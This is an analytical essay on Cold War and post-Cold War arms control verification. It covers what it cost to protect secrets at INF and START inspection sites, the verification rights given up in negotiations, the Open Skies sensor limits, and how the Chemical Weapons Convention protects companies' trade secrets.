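The preparations at Votkinsk are the best documented, partly because American planners were there for some of them. American officials first visited in February 1988 to explain what the monitors would need. That spring Englund and another senior officer of the inspection agency, Colonel George Connell, toured the future portal with a small delegation. They watched a test of rail scales in the plant's rail yard and saw the device that Soviet engineers proposed for measuring missile stages. The visit let the Soviet side settle in advance which parts of the plant the Americans would use, and so which they had no reason to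 see. Soviet builders began work on the monitors' permanent housing and portal buildings the following winter.

At the chemical depot at Shikhany, the hosts applied fresh paint, resurfaced roads and brushed the ground. An American official told the Los Angeles Times that they did this as a defence against sampling, not for appearances. They could have had both motives, since officials often smarten up a site before important guests arrive.

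The suspicion was reasonable because traces of a chemical agent or its breakdown products can remain in soil and on painted surfaces, and an analyst might learn from a sample what had been stored at a depot. Paint and asphalt would hide a secret formula, but they would also hide an agent that the government had not admitted to having. The visitors at Shikhany had no treaty right to samples to test their suspicions, since the Chemical Weapons Convention was still years away.

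American hosts had the same worry once that convention gave inspectors the right to take samples. Under the On-Site Inspection Agency's checklist, managers were to mark places where a sample's contents or location might reveal too much. They were also to propose sampling points themselves and have an alternative ready in case the inspectors asked for a sensitive place.

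## How much did the protection cost?

There seems to be no published figure for the cost of protecting secrets alone. The escorts who kept Soviet inspectors out of restricted areas also met them at the airport and interpreted for them, and their pay was counted as an inspection cost. The closest estimate is in a September 1990 study by the Congressional Budget Office (CBO), which estimated what the INF Treaty was costing the United States and used that experience to forecast the cost of START and four other accords. Its tables can be used to separate the cost of hosting inspectors from other costs, and then to identify some of the spending that protected secrets.

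CBO measured total economic cost, meaning what the government might pay a private firm to do all the work. Its estimates include the full daily cost of a sergeant who escorted inspectors for a week, even though the Army would have paid him anyway. The treaties therefore added no more than these sums to the federal budget, and probably less. All the figures are in 1990 dollars. If a 1990 dollar bought roughly what $2.50 buys now, the INF Treaty's one-time cost of $300 million to $520 million would be $750 million to $1.3 billion today, and its annual cost of $35 million to $75 million would be about $90 million to $190 million.

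### Hosting cost more than inspecting

The table shows CBO's estimates for the INF Treaty, in millions of 1990 dollars.

| Item | One-time cost | Annual cost |
|---|---|---|
| Hosting: the portal at Magna | 105–110 | 20–30 |
| Hosting: inspections at US bases | 10–55 | 1–10 |
| Inspecting: the portal at Votkinsk | 45–50 | 10–20 |
| Inspecting: inspections at Soviet bases | 15–25 | 1–2 |
| Destroying US missiles and watching the Soviet Union destroy its own | 70–165 | – |
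| Research and development | 50–100 | – |
| Planning and management | 5–15 | 5–15 |
| Total (annual total rounded) | 300–520 | 35–75 |

Hosting accounted for roughly a third of the one-time costs and more than half of the annual costs. Protection cost less than that, because the hosting costs also included buses, meals and a perimeter fence that Soviet monitors needed to do their job.

Hosting inspections cost more per base than carrying them out, which suggests that preparation mattered. The United States had 31 declared bases, and hosting the first and last inspections there cost between $0.3 million and $1.8 million per base. Sending Americans to 133 Soviet bases for the same kinds of inspection cost less than $0.2 million per base. Staff numbers don't explain the difference, since CBO assumed ten Americans for a short-notice inspection whether they were escorting or inspecting. CBO put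 the cost of modifying a base, planning for inspectors and holding practice inspections at $250,000 to $1 million, which could account for most of the difference. Krass (1996), in *The Costs, Risks, and Benefits of Arms Control*, also attributes the higher cost of hosting to preparing sites to protect their secrets.

### The $100 million around Magna

The largest identifiable security expense was the communications work near the Utah plant, which reportedly cost $100 million. CBO does not say whether the $105 million to $110 million it gives for setting up the Magna portal includes that sum. It probably does, because the study names communications security among the early costs of a treaty but does not list it separately from portal construction. The only other item for American sites that reaches $100 million is destroying missiles.

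If the portal figure includes the sum, $5 million to $10 million remains for the fence, the road and the monitors' housing. That is plausible, since the Soviet side flew in its own monitoring building and the American portal at Votkinsk cost the same amount without its $40 million X-ray machine. However, the $40 million includes development work that CBO may have counted elsewhere.

The study's breakdown by agency fits less well. It lists one-time INF costs of $105 million to $190 million for the military services and intelligence agencies, which were responsible for communications security. The low figure would not cover both the communications work and the destruction of American missiles. The breakdown also totals $50 million to $100 million less than the main INF estimate, so CBO may have left out some of the communications work.

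Communications security probably accounted for more than nine-tenths of the cost of opening the Magna portal. It made up between a fifth and a third of the treaty's total one-time cost, and it cost more than running all INF inspections, at home and abroad, for a year. With about 30 Soviet monitors in residence, that was more than $3 million per monitor.

The protection was a somewhat better bargain than this comparison makes it look. Links secured against the monitors were probably also harder for satellites and other eavesdroppers to intercept, and they stayed that way after the monitors left. Some of the $100 million therefore bought protection that the United States might have wanted anyway, though it almost certainly would not have started with this part of Utah if no Soviet monitors had been moving in.

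### Three weeks at the portal

Soviet monitors at Magna worked in shifts of about three weeks, with about 15 rotations a year. CBO counted 50 to 60 American staff for hosting each rotation, at $250 a day for a member of the armed forces and $500 for a contractor. It doubled the number of days to allow for preparation, debriefing and rest, so 21 days on site counted as 42 paid days.

Sixty contractors for 42 days would cost $1.26 million, close to CBO's upper figure of $1.25 million for personnel. A team of 50, with a little over half from the armed forces, gives its lower figure of $750,000. Transport added $60,000 to $160,000 per rotation, bringing the total for 15 rotations to $12 million to $21 million a year. CBO put the annual cost of the Magna portal at $20 million to $30 million but did not itemise the remaining $8 million or $9 million, some of which may have gone on upkeep of the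 site.

At Votkinsk the United States needed only 30 people per rotation. The same calculation gives $10 million to $12 million a year, at the low end of CBO's range of $10 million to $20 million.

Hosting a group of resident monitors therefore took 20 to 30 more Americans than staffing one. According to CBO, the host had to supply escorts, translators and security staff. At CBO's daily rates, the extra people cost $3 million to $9 million a year. If that continued for the treaty's 13 years of inspections, it would total $40 million to $120 million, comparable to the cost of the communications work. Some of these people would have been needed even without fears of espionage, because the monitors needed interpreters and transport.

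### Who paid

The inspecting country paid its own people and covered their flights to the point of entry. The host paid for travel inside the country, escorts, meals and lodging. At a portal, the host also built the fence, the roads and the inspectors' housing, while the inspecting country bought its own sensors.

The host paid for most of its own protection. The X-ray machine at Votkinsk was an exception, because the United States bought it and so paid for the design restriction that protected a Soviet secret. CBO did not separate the cost of that restriction from the rest of the $40 million.

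According to Krass, American researchers were also developing a small chemical analyser for inspectors under the chemical weapons treaty that would detect banned agents but not most legitimate chemicals. Most of the research went into restrictions of this kind, which would add substantially to the instrument's price.

Moscow was more frugal. CBO thought the Soviets had decided against an X-ray machine at Magna partly to save money. They also flew many of their inspectors to the United States on Aeroflot, the Soviet airline, which was cheaper but made the inspections less of a surprise.

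Under the two treaties on nuclear testing, the visitors were to pay for nearly everything except the construction of lodging. The host would still have had to watch the foreign specialists. For each large test, they might spend about ten weeks close to the shaft that held the nuclear device. Krass expected that effective counterintelligence at the Nevada test site would have added significantly to the cost. The two countries had stopped testing by the time he wrote, so the inspection agency was spending only about $4 million a year to stay ready.

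The military services and intelligence agencies would bear most of the US government's costs under the new treaties, in some cases as much as three-quarters. CBO warned that they might have to pay for fences, lodging and other early preparations with money Congress had voted for something else, because Congress might not want to fund a treaty it had not yet approved.

### Shrouds and stopped production lines

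For START, CBO estimated that shrouds and written plans for a suspect-site inspection would cost $50,000 to $250,000 per site. Disruption from the inspection itself would cost up to $1 million at a base. At a factory it would cost $100,000 to $5 million, including compensation to private owners for lost output.

Disruption explains the most lopsided forecast in the CBO study. CBO expected 10 to 20 suspect-site inspections a year in each country. Inspecting Soviet sites would cost the United States $1 million to $2 million a year, while hosting Soviet inspectors would cost $1 million to $100 million. Ten factory inspections at $100,000 each give the lower hosting figure, and twenty at $5 million each give the upper.

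A factory might lose output because inspectors were in the way or because its manager had stopped the line to keep them from seeing it. Only the second loss is a cost of protection, but the two would be hard to separate. A plan and a set of covers might also save as much as they cost, if they let a factory restart sooner.

The cost to chemical plants was similarly uncertain. Krass cited Office of Technology Assessment estimates of $10,000 to $500,000 per inspection, depending partly on how much inspectors disrupted production. He thought the American chemical industry as a whole would pay about $5 million a year.

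Hosting was cheap where inspectors stayed outside facilities. A foreign observation flight under the Open Skies Treaty would cost the United States about $25,000 that it could not recover. This covered ground support, security for the aircraft, an escort team and checks on how the visitors processed their images. It did not include whatever military bases and companies spent on hiding things from the cameras, an amount Krass called unpredictable. An American flight abroad would cost $100,000 to $150,000 for the aircraft alone.

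Overprotection could cost more than any of these visits. If 1,000 American sites had prepared plans and shrouds for START at CBO's prices, they would have spent between $50 million and $250 million. At 10 to 20 inspections a year, Soviet teams could have visited at most 300 of them during the treaty's 15 years, so at least 700 would have prepared for inspections that never happened. Some of that spending would have been reasonable, since a host cannot know which sites the inspectors will choose, but DTIRP tried to reduce this kind of expense.

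Portals could cost much more per site. CBO expected Soviet monitors at four or five American plants under START, and estimated that preparing the plants would cost $60 million to $350 million. Preparing a single plant might cost $15 million, or $110 million if it resembled Magna.

These costs affected the terms of the treaty. According to Krass, the first American draft of START provided for five portals but the final treaty allowed only one, and cost was an important reason for the change. He also says cost helped persuade the United States to accept special access visits instead of genuine challenge inspections.

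### Forecasts and audits

Later figures were mostly lower than CBO's. Krass reports that in 1991 the General Accounting Office (GAO), which audited government spending for Congress, put the cost of monitoring both portals under the INF Treaty at $12.4 million a year in 1989 dollars, compared with CBO's $30 million to $50 million. GAO expected American inspections at Soviet bases to cost $7.5 million over ten years, below CBO's $10 million to $20 million. In 1992 the Institute for Defense Analyses, a research institute that works for the Pentagon, estimated that monitoring the treaty over its whole life would cost $490 million, compared with CBO's $641 million to $1,216 million.

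Krass concluded that on-site inspection had consistently been cheaper than officials predicted. The evidence supports him for inspections abroad but is weaker for hosting, because the later totals omitted protection costs such as the FBI's counterintelligence work and some of the preparations for Soviet inspections at American bases overseas. The inspection agency's budget also left out most of its staff costs, because the services kept paying the military personnel they lent it. GAO's *Arms Control* (1991) is the unclassified version of a classified report, so the public figures may be incomplete.

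Missing salaries explain only part of the difference at the portals. Even if every American at Magna and Votkinsk had been in the armed forces, leaving out their pay, at CBO's rate of $250 a day, would have cut the forecast by only $13 million to $14 million a year. CBO's lowest estimate would still have been about $16 million, compared with the auditors' $12.4 million. The forecast seems to have been too high, but by less than the difference between the published figures. CBO had relied on interviews with officials at the agencies that would do the work, who had little reason to underestimate the cost.

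Krass estimated that hidden costs typically add a few per cent to the visible ones, but his own evidence suggests they add more. He cites Gregory Govan, a former director of the inspection agency, who said that its budget was under $100 million and that it also had the use of about $30 million in military salaries. Those salaries alone add at least 30 per cent.

CBO estimated that the first inspections of American bases in Europe under the treaty on Conventional Forces in Europe (CFE), which limited tanks, artillery and aircraft, would cost between $20 million and $385 million. The range was wide partly because nobody knew how much preparation the bases would need. In December 1993 GAO estimated that the whole treaty would cost the United States a little over $134 million in its first three years. That included destroying equipment and inspecting other countries, so preparing the American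 bases must have cost far less than CBO's upper figure.

Destroying missiles under the INF Treaty cost about what CBO had forecast. The Army and Air Force spent $128 million, near the top of CBO's range of $55 million to $135 million. CBO's errors were mainly in estimating the cost of inspections, which governments had less experience with.

Krass had only cost forecasts for START, because inspections had begun in March 1995, less than a year before he published. He assumed that the forecasts already included security for special access visits, a cost he thought could be substantial.

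### Nine billion dollars a year

CBO expected START and the CFE Treaty to save at least $9 billion a year once both were in full effect, because the United States would keep fewer troops and weapons. Hosting inspectors under the two treaties would cost $72 million to $335 million a year, less than 4 per cent of the savings. In the first year or two the treaties might cost more than they saved, because much of the spending on portals, base preparations and weapons destruction would come early.

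The INF Treaty produced smaller savings. The two American missile programmes it ended had cost about $6 billion up to 1987, according to GAO's *INF Treaty* (1988), but most of that money had already been spent. Krass reports GAO estimates that the treaty would save $219 million in 1988 and $240 million in 1989. The communications work around Magna would have used up almost half of the first year's savings.

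The $9 billion figure also depends on how many of the cuts the treaties caused. CBO acknowledged that some or all of them might have happened anyway, because the Soviet threat in Europe was already receding. But it argued that Moscow was unlikely to destroy its heavy missiles or thousands of tanks without a treaty, and that Washington might not make large cuts until Moscow did. If the treaties caused only a tenth of the expected savings, hosting inspectors would have cost between 8 and 37 per cent of what the treaties saved. Near 37 per cent, that cost would have been a serious argument in the negotiations.

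## How much verification was given up to protect secrets?

Governments could roughly estimate what they spent on protecting secrets, but it is harder to estimate how much that protection weakened inspections, because nobody knows which violations stricter inspections would have found. Krass doubted that anyone in the US government had rigorously compared the secrets lost through inspections with those gained, because neither can be measured. The best evidence is the inspection rights that negotiators asked for and then gave up, and what American officials later told the Senate they could not check.

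### From "anytime, anywhere" to a request

In the first round of INF talks, from 1980 to 1983, the United States asked for inspections "anytime, anywhere", with almost unlimited access to missile-related sites. Soviet negotiators refused. Coe and Vaynman recount in *Why Arms Control Is So Rare* (2019) that American policymakers eventually concluded that they could not accept their own proposal either, because Soviet inspectors would have had the same rights in the United States. The CIA even recommended doing without inspections.

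From 1986 American negotiators asked for less access. The INF Treaty limited inspectors to listed sites, so American inspectors would have had no right to enter an unlisted warehouse even if the Soviet Union had hidden SS-20s there.

The demand for wider access continued for a few more years in the START talks. On 10 December 1987 Reagan and Gorbachev agreed that the new treaty should allow short-notice inspections wherever either side thought the other might be secretly making, storing or deploying strategic weapons. The inspections would follow "agreed-upon procedures", which left the details to the negotiators. Lippitz and Strait wrote in November 1989 that the United States had strongly advocated such inspections. The treaty that the two countries signed in July 1991 replaced them with special access visits, which the host could refuse.

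### How a special access visit worked

If Soviet analysts noticed long crates arriving by rail at an American aircraft plant and suspected that it was secretly assembling missiles, Moscow could request a special access visit, because the provision covered every facility in the United States. Escorts usually had nine hours to deliver inspectors to a declared base, but for a special access visit Washington could take enough time to prepare the plant before granting the request.

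The two governments would then negotiate what the visitors could see at that plant, perhaps only the rail dock and the one hall large enough for a missile. Washington could also propose another way to answer the question, such as opening a crate outdoors. If no arrangement protected the plant's secrets, Washington could refuse. The Senate Intelligence Committee considered this flexibility the key to limiting the cost of the visits and the loss of sensitive information.

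The Defense Department issued guidance for requests to visit its own sites or its contractors. Officials had to quickly identify the sensitive work at the site and deal with the security concerns before the government decided whether to admit the visitors. A private company with no defence contracts would also have to agree to a visit, though the government did not expect a request to visit one.

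A cheating government would have had the same options. It could use the preparation time to remove a missile, negotiate a route that avoided the important building, or refuse the visit. Cheating would still have been risky, because satellites could watch the site during the negotiations and a refusal would look suspicious. But the treaty allowed refusals, so a refusal alone could not prove a violation. The United States could hardly have treated a Soviet refusal as proof of cheating while reserving its own right to turn away Soviet visitors.

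### What START left unchecked

The committee's 1992 report listed several areas where American negotiators had accepted weaker verification in return for "greater security or flexibility for U.S. military programs". The most serious concerned mobile missiles, which travel on trucks or trains and are hard for satellites to track. The negotiators had pressed for portal monitoring at the plants that made solid-fuel rocket motors, and for an account of every motor. A full count of motors would have shown roughly how many missiles the Soviet Union could build, wherever it assembled them.

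Soviet negotiators resisted, and the United States gave up the demand in return for concessions on its B-1 and B-2 bombers. START allowed portal monitoring only at final assembly plants for mobile missiles. Monitors there could count the missiles leaving a declared plant but could not detect motors sent to a secret one. The chief American negotiator acknowledged that, compared with the earlier American proposal, the treaty gave "less confidence" that nobody was making, storing or assembling extra missiles at undeclared sites. The committee called the American ability to monitor mobile missiles not on launchers "questionable".

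Bombers and their cruise missiles also got lighter checks. Satellites could easily count the aircraft, but American intelligence was less confident about how many cruise missiles a bomber carried, how far they could fly and whether they had nuclear warheads. This was partly because START's rules on telemetry, the data a missile radios to the ground during a test flight, did not apply to bombers or cruise missiles. Officials told the committee that for bombers they had given "greater weight to avoiding intrusiveness" and to operational flexibility than to better verification. They said bombers made war less likely and mattered more to American forces than to Russian ones.

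The United States also insisted on keeping limits on sea-launched cruise missiles out of the treaty, so treaty inspections did not cover them. The Soviet Union did the same for its Backfire bomber. The telemetry rules allowed some exemptions for ballistic missile tests, but the committee did not expect these to cause major problems.

Only some of this was given up to protect secrets. The wish to avoid intrusive checks on bombers, particularly the stealthy B-2, comes closest to this. Washington mainly wanted to keep its sea-launched cruise missiles because it was ahead in them and had just used them in the Gulf War, and it had also failed to find a limit it could verify. The committee recorded Soviet resistance over the motor plants but did not explain it, and Soviet officials may have cared about secrecy, cost or both.

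American officials remained fairly confident overall. They could count missiles in silos, submarine missiles and bombers with "virtual certainty". The Director of Central Intelligence could neither confirm nor refute the Soviet figures for stored missiles, but he judged that Moscow had not kept a large programme to hide several hundred or more. A smaller hidden stock was still possible. A stock of 200 single-warhead missiles would have added about 3 per cent to the 6,000 warheads the treaty allowed.

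The Joint Staff, which advises the heads of the American armed services, repeatedly concluded that the military risk from these gaps was low, arguing that bombers and cruise missiles flew too slowly to be much use in a surprise attack and that Russia had little military reason to cheat. The committee was not fully satisfied. It wanted the service chiefs to specify how much cheating would matter, preferably before the intelligence agencies published their cheating scenarios, but the chiefs declined to say how many hidden missiles would be significant. The committee also warned that countries sometimes break treaties for reasons that make little military sense to Americans. The armed forces also had an interest in the outcome, since lighter checks on bombers and cruise missiles protected their own programmes.

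The committee's confidence in the treaty depended heavily on the collapse of the Soviet Union. The committee wrote that the gaps "would prompt much more concern" if that country were still united and aggressive. But the Soviet Union still existed when negotiators accepted the gaps and the two sides signed the treaty.

### How much detection is enough

Lippitz and Strait offered a way to think about what is lost when inspection rights are weakened. They expected the Soviet Union to do whatever it could to keep suspect-site inspections from catching a violation, but argued that the inspections might still be worthwhile because a government that feared being caught might decide not to cheat.

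Their model gives the host's best outcome, cheating without a response, a value of 1, and its worst, a false accusation while it is complying, a value of 0. The value of complying in peace is C, and the value of being caught cheating is D. The chance that the inspecting side responds if the host cheats is x, and the chance that it leaves an honest host alone is y. The host does better by complying when

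x(1 − D) + yC > 1.

Suppose C is 0.8, D is 0.2 and the inspecting side leaves an honest host alone 95 per cent of the time. The host then does better by complying as long as its chance of being caught cheating is above 30 per cent. At 40 per cent, complying is worth 0.76 and cheating 0.68. If access limits cut the chance to 25 per cent, cheating is worth 0.80 and becomes the better choice. A cut from 80 to 50 per cent would not change the host's decision. These values are invented, and no government published its own, but they show that the harm done by an access limit depends on the chance of detection that remains.

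By this reasoning, the gaps in START's verification were acceptable if Moscow valued the treaty highly and gained little from a few extra missiles. The Joint Staff made the second claim. The right of refusal is harder to defend if the benefits of cheating are large.

### Open Skies and its deliberately poor cameras

Under the Open Skies Treaty, a host had to let foreign aircraft fly over any part of its territory, except for flight safety reasons, so it relied on limiting what the aircraft could record. The Senate Select Committee on Intelligence's *Intelligence and Security Implications of the Treaty on Open Skies* (1993) reports that American officials worried that a Russian aircraft might carry hidden sensors and that its crew might try to recruit Americans they met. They also worried that even permitted cameras might photograph a weapons test or equipment left outdoors. Other members,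 including countries that had never had satellites, could buy copies of the pictures, and there was a small risk that terrorists would get hold of them.

Negotiators addressed many of these worries by setting technical limits on sensors. NATO had first proposed allowing any kind of imaging sensor. The final treaty let optical cameras record details down to 30 centimetres, enough to tell a tank from a truck but not to study a particular model of tank. The limit for infrared sensors was 50 centimetres, because Soviet negotiators argued that sharper images would help an enemy plan attacks. The limit for radar was 3 metres, largely because the United States did not want to export better radar technology. The Pentagon then had to develop a reliable radar with a resolution low enough to comply.

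The treaty banned equipment for intercepting signals and required all sensors to be commercially available to every member, which made it harder to disguise a secret one. The host could inspect the aircraft, demand a demonstration flight of up to two hours and put its own monitors on board. The visitors also had to submit a flight plan and wait 24 hours, during which an alert system would warn American sites so that they could move equipment indoors or stop a test. If the host still did not trust the aircraft, it could make the visitors use a host aircraft instead, known as the "taxi option".

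The United States kept the right to require visitors to use American aircraft but said it did not intend to exercise it, because letting them bring their own built more confidence. The committee also favored restraint because Moscow might respond by insisting on Russian aircraft, whose cameras would give the United States poorer coverage during the first years.

Before any flights had taken place under the treaty, the committee concluded that they would expose "little or no sensitive defense information" beyond what the government was prepared to show. But monitors on board would find it hard to check the exact height and angle at which a crew used each camera. If they caught a violation, the treaty gave them no clear means, short of force, to stop the crew from leaving with the pictures.

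It also found that the United States would learn little from its own flights, since its satellites already took better pictures. It concluded that the treaty did not achieve the information gains that "may once have been a goal" of the government. It recommended that after the first year or two the United States use its full quota of flights only if they were likely to produce significant information. The limits that protected American bases therefore also made the flights much less useful to Washington. Smaller European countries still gained a good deal, since many had no other way to count their neighbours' tanks.

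### Enough transparency, but not too much

Coe and Vaynman argue that arms control is rare because inspectors who saw enough to rule out cheating would also learn things that could help defeat the state they inspected. Arms races are expensive, so rivals should often be able to agree on limits that leave both better off. Fear of cheating doesn't fully explain why they fail to, because a state could remove that fear by letting inspectors see enough.

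Their model has one state that might arm secretly and another that monitors it and could respond with war or an arms build-up. More openness makes cheating easier to detect, but it also improves the monitoring state's chances in a conflict. The first state would cheat if openness fell below a minimum level, and above a maximum level the monitoring state would gain more by exploiting what it had learned than by keeping the agreement. If the minimum is higher than the maximum, the two states cannot reach a deal, even though it would save them both money.

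The minimum rises when a state could arm quickly in secret or would gain a lot by doing so. The maximum falls when other secrets lie close to whatever the inspectors must check. In the model, states would always reach a deal if inspections exposed only cheating, however great the temptation to cheat. Lippitz and Strait's formula also gives a minimum but no maximum, because they treated the loss of secrets as a separate harm.

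Coe and Vaynman test the argument on three historical rivalries. Between the world wars, the great powers limited large warships without inspectors, because spies and newspapers would soon notice a battleship under construction. Limits on armies and aircraft would have needed inspections, which Britain resisted because they would reveal how small its stocks of war material were. The First Lord of the Admiralty worried about exposing the "bareness of the cupboard". If France found out, it might stop trusting Britain's promise to defend it against Germany. Britain was hiding a weakness that rivals could exploit, while later American hosts worried mostly about protecting their strengths.

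UNSCOM had found that the security forces hiding Iraq's weapons programmes also guarded Saddam Hussein. His palaces were large enough to hide banned work, but inspecting them would also reveal how his guards protected him, at a time when the United States was trying to help his opponents overthrow him. In recordings captured after the 2003 invasion, Saddam and his officials discuss whether giving in to the inspectors would endanger the regime. Coe and Vaynman report that Iraq also planned to restart its weapons programmes once sanctions ended, which gave it another reason to keep inspectors at a distance. They therefore go too far in concluding that, without the danger to the regime, Iraq would have had no reason to refuse even the most intrusive inspections.

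Their third case is the Cold War. Talks on freezing missile numbers failed in 1964, when satellites were not yet good enough to verify a freeze. Satellites were good enough by the time strategic arms talks began in 1969, and the two sides agreed on limits without inspectors. Coe and Vaynman calculate that the three rivalries account for almost 40 per cent of the world's military spending over two centuries. This suggests that the problem is widespread, but does not show how much of that spending a solution would have prevented.

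### Does the theory fit INF and START?

The INF Treaty fits the theory fairly well. In the early 1980s both sides thought the proposed inspections were too dangerous. They reached agreement after the United States reduced its demands and devised a sensor for Votkinsk that protected Soviet missile designs. Coe and Vaynman also cite memoirs and accounts of Politburo meetings which suggest that Soviet leaders changed their minds about the danger, deciding that their generals' objections had more to do with bureaucratic excess and incompetence than with military risk.

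That second change is awkward for the theory. The new inspection plan exposed fewer secrets, but Soviet leaders had also begun to worry less about the secrets still at risk. If so, Gorbachev's politics, which the model does not try to explain, are part of the explanation. Another danger is calling a risk mild because the two sides signed a treaty. Coe and Vaynman reduce this danger by using evidence of what officials thought at the time, though memoirs written after a successful negotiation may play down earlier fears.

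Coe and Vaynman did not test the theory on START, which is a harder case because its inspectors examined weapons that the host was going to keep. Their checks therefore came closer to the host's secrets. The theory predicts that fewer kinds of inspection would be acceptable in such a case. The negotiators reached an agreement by treating each type of weapon separately. They accepted close inspection of missiles in silos, relied on lighter checks for bombers, left out sea-launched cruise missiles and let hosts refuse visits to undeclared sites.

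START also shows that the minimum certainty a government requires can change. American negotiators accepted less certainty about mobile missiles as relations with Moscow improved, so a treaty that might have looked too weak in 1983 became acceptable in 1991. Coe and Vaynman's model can account for this, because a state with less to gain from cheating needs less monitoring, but it cannot predict how much certainty a government will give up.

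### Technologies with many uses

According to a second theory, the difficulty of reaching agreement depends on the technology that a treaty limits. If military and civilian versions look alike, inspectors have to examine them closely to tell them apart. If armed forces and companies use the technology for many purposes, close inspection will also expose work unrelated to the treaty. Agreement should be hardest when both conditions hold.

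The United States and the Soviet Union tried and failed three times between 1978 and 1989 to ban weapons that attack satellites. A spacecraft that can dock with a satellite to repair it can also wreck it, so a ban would have required inspectors to examine spacecraft with ordinary jobs. The Reagan administration told Congress in 1984 that such inspections could reveal too much. Biotechnology raises a similar problem, and talks on an inspection protocol for the Biological Weapons Convention also failed.

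This theory fits much of START. Long-range ballistic missiles have few uses, and by the 1970s their silos looked quite different from civilian launch pads, so inspecting them revealed relatively little about anything else. Bombers and cruise missiles perform many military tasks, and START's checks on them were its weakest.

The INF Treaty is a partial exception, because it allowed intrusive inspections for ground-launched cruise missiles, which armies could use in many ways. The limits on access and the 13-year inspection period made this easier to accept. The complete ban probably did too, because a single banned missile found after the destruction deadline would have been a violation, so inspectors did not need to study how the host used any it kept.

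The motor plants are the clearest case that doesn't fit the theory. Motors for long-range missiles have few other uses, so according to the theory, monitors at the gates would expose little beyond missile production. Soviet negotiators still refused to admit monitors, and Washington accepted the refusal in exchange for better terms on two bombers.

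## How were private companies' trade secrets protected?

Under INF and START, the American factories that received inspectors belonged to the government or to defence contractors such as Hercules, whose main customer, the US government, had negotiated the treaties. The Chemical Weapons Convention (CWC) also sent inspectors to civilian companies, because some of the chemicals used to make weapons also go into pesticides, inks and plastics. These companies had not signed the treaty, and most had never had to guard secrets from a foreign government.

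Companies also feared their competitors. A chemical company may have spent years finding the right catalyst or reaction temperature, and a rival could use that knowledge at once. An inspector from a friendly country was little comfort, since the company's main competitor might be based there. Unlike a patented invention, which stays protected after it is published, a trade secret loses most of its value once competitors know it.

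American companies also had a legal right, in most cases, to turn away inspectors who had no warrant. The Fourth Amendment to the US Constitution forbids unreasonable searches, and in 1978 the Supreme Court ruled in favour of an Idaho electrical and plumbing firm that had refused entry to a federal workplace safety inspector. The Court held that the government generally needed a warrant to inspect a business without the owner's consent, though a judge could grant one under a general inspection plan, without evidence against the firm. A treaty cannot override the Constitution, so the same rule applied when the government brought in foreign inspectors.

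### What the Senate heard about START

START largely avoided this problem, because the host could refuse a special access visit, and a visit to a private firm with no defence contracts would also need the firm's consent. In 1992 the executive branch told the Senate Intelligence Committee that it would consult such a firm closely, respect its constitutional protections and agree the procedures for each visit with the firm and the requesting country.

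The committee wanted a proper policy. In August, a year after START was signed, the State Department wrote that it fully shared the view that the treaty should not put "the proprietary secrets of U.S. companies in jeopardy". The government was still working out what it would do, but the department promised that it would write internal procedures before the treaty took effect. These would say which agencies would review requests to visit government sites, contractors and private firms. Officials would weigh commercial interests as well as security.

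A firm's right to refuse inspection posed little risk to missile verification, because few private firms without defence contracts could assemble a long-range missile. The same right would have done much more damage in a chemical weapons treaty, since civilian plants were among the places inspectors most needed to see.

### Practice inspections

The chemical weapons talks in Geneva lasted more than a decade, which gave governments time to test inspections at working plants. The United States held a trial in 1989 at a commercial plant in West Virginia. Companies learned from such trials which records and equipment inspectors would ask for, while negotiators could still change the rules. American chemical manufacturers worked with the negotiators and later supported ratification, partly because they did not want the public to associate them with poison gas.

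Challenge inspections, made at short notice at sites the host would rather keep closed, were the more difficult case. British officials began practising them at British military sites in the late 1980s. They concluded that they could protect secrets by negotiating access one building at a time, and British diplomats promoted this approach, which became known as managed access.

In 1984 the United States proposed that chemical weapons inspectors be allowed to go anywhere at short notice, with no right of refusal. By 1991 it had retreated from that position, much as it had in the INF talks, and supported managed access instead. The practice inspections had shown that an honest host could protect itself. They were less informative about dishonest hosts, because the people playing the host had nothing illegal to hide.

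### What inspectors may write down and keep

The Chemical Weapons Convention (CWC) has an *Annex on the Protection of Confidential Information*, which binds members as fully as the main text does. Under the annex, the Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW) may ask only for the minimum information it needs. A government can have information about its companies treated as confidential simply by designating it so. Inspectors take as little as possible away from a site, and the most sensitive plans and photographs can be kept locked up there.

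The restrictions on OPCW inspectors are stricter than those in the nuclear treaties. Unlike INF inspectors, they may not pass what they learn to any government, including their own, or to any other outsider. They also may not record information they come across by accident that is unrelated to compliance. A host government must be notified at least 30 days before an OPCW employee gains access to confidential information about activities on its territory.

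At their first meeting, in May 1997, the treaty's members approved a detailed secrecy policy that included a classification system for documents (OPCW, 1997). The tests of sensitivity in the OPCW's *Confidentiality Supplement* (2008) include how much disclosing a piece of information could harm a commercial firm and how much advantage it could give someone else. A company's reactor design could therefore qualify for protection even if it had no military value.

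All staff sign individual secrecy agreements that cover their employment and the five years after it. The annex also forbids them to disclose confidential information after they leave, with no time limit. This matters because inspectors can normally serve for no more than seven years. Many are experienced industrial chemists, and some presumably return to industry, where a competitor of an inspected company could hire them. Their former employer would have little power over them by then.

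If a government alleges a leak, the OPCW's director-general must investigate promptly. He can discipline staff and, in serious cases, waive their immunity so that a court can try them. A special commission settles disputes that also involve a member state. But the OPCW is not liable for leaks by its staff, so an injured company cannot claim compensation from it under the treaty.

### How a challenge inspection would work

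Most industry inspections are routine visits to plants that governments have already declared. Leslie-Anne Levy of the Henry L. Stimson Center wrote in the UNIDIR journal in 1999 that companies get 36 to 120 hours' notice, depending on the type of plant. The briefing on arrival can last no more than three hours. Any written agreement between the government and the OPCW about a plant specifies which areas inspectors may enter and how they may take samples.

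Challenge inspections are more intrusive. A member state can request one at any facility, declared or not, according to the Center for Nonproliferation Studies. The host government cannot refuse, and only a three-quarters majority of the OPCW's Executive Council, or 31 of its 41 members, can stop the inspection.

*Challenge Inspections Pursuant to Article IX*, on the US Chemical Weapons Convention Web Site, reproduces the rules. They set the following deadlines for an undeclared site, counted from the inspectors' arrival in the country:

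| Time | What happens |
|---|---|
| At least 12 hours before arrival | The OPCW tells the host government which site the team will inspect |
| Within 12 hours | The host starts recording vehicles that leave the site |
| Within 24 hours | The host accepts the boundary proposed by the accusing state or suggests another |
| Within 36 hours | The host brings the inspectors to the boundary |
| Within 108 hours | The host gives the inspectors access inside |

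A company could have five days between the warning and the first inspector entering a building, mainly because negotiations over the boundary can take up to 72 hours at the site. A missile base under START usually had nine hours to prepare after the inspectors named it. If the two sides still disagree after negotiating, the host's version of the boundary stands. Once inside, the team has 84 hours to finish unless the host agrees to more.

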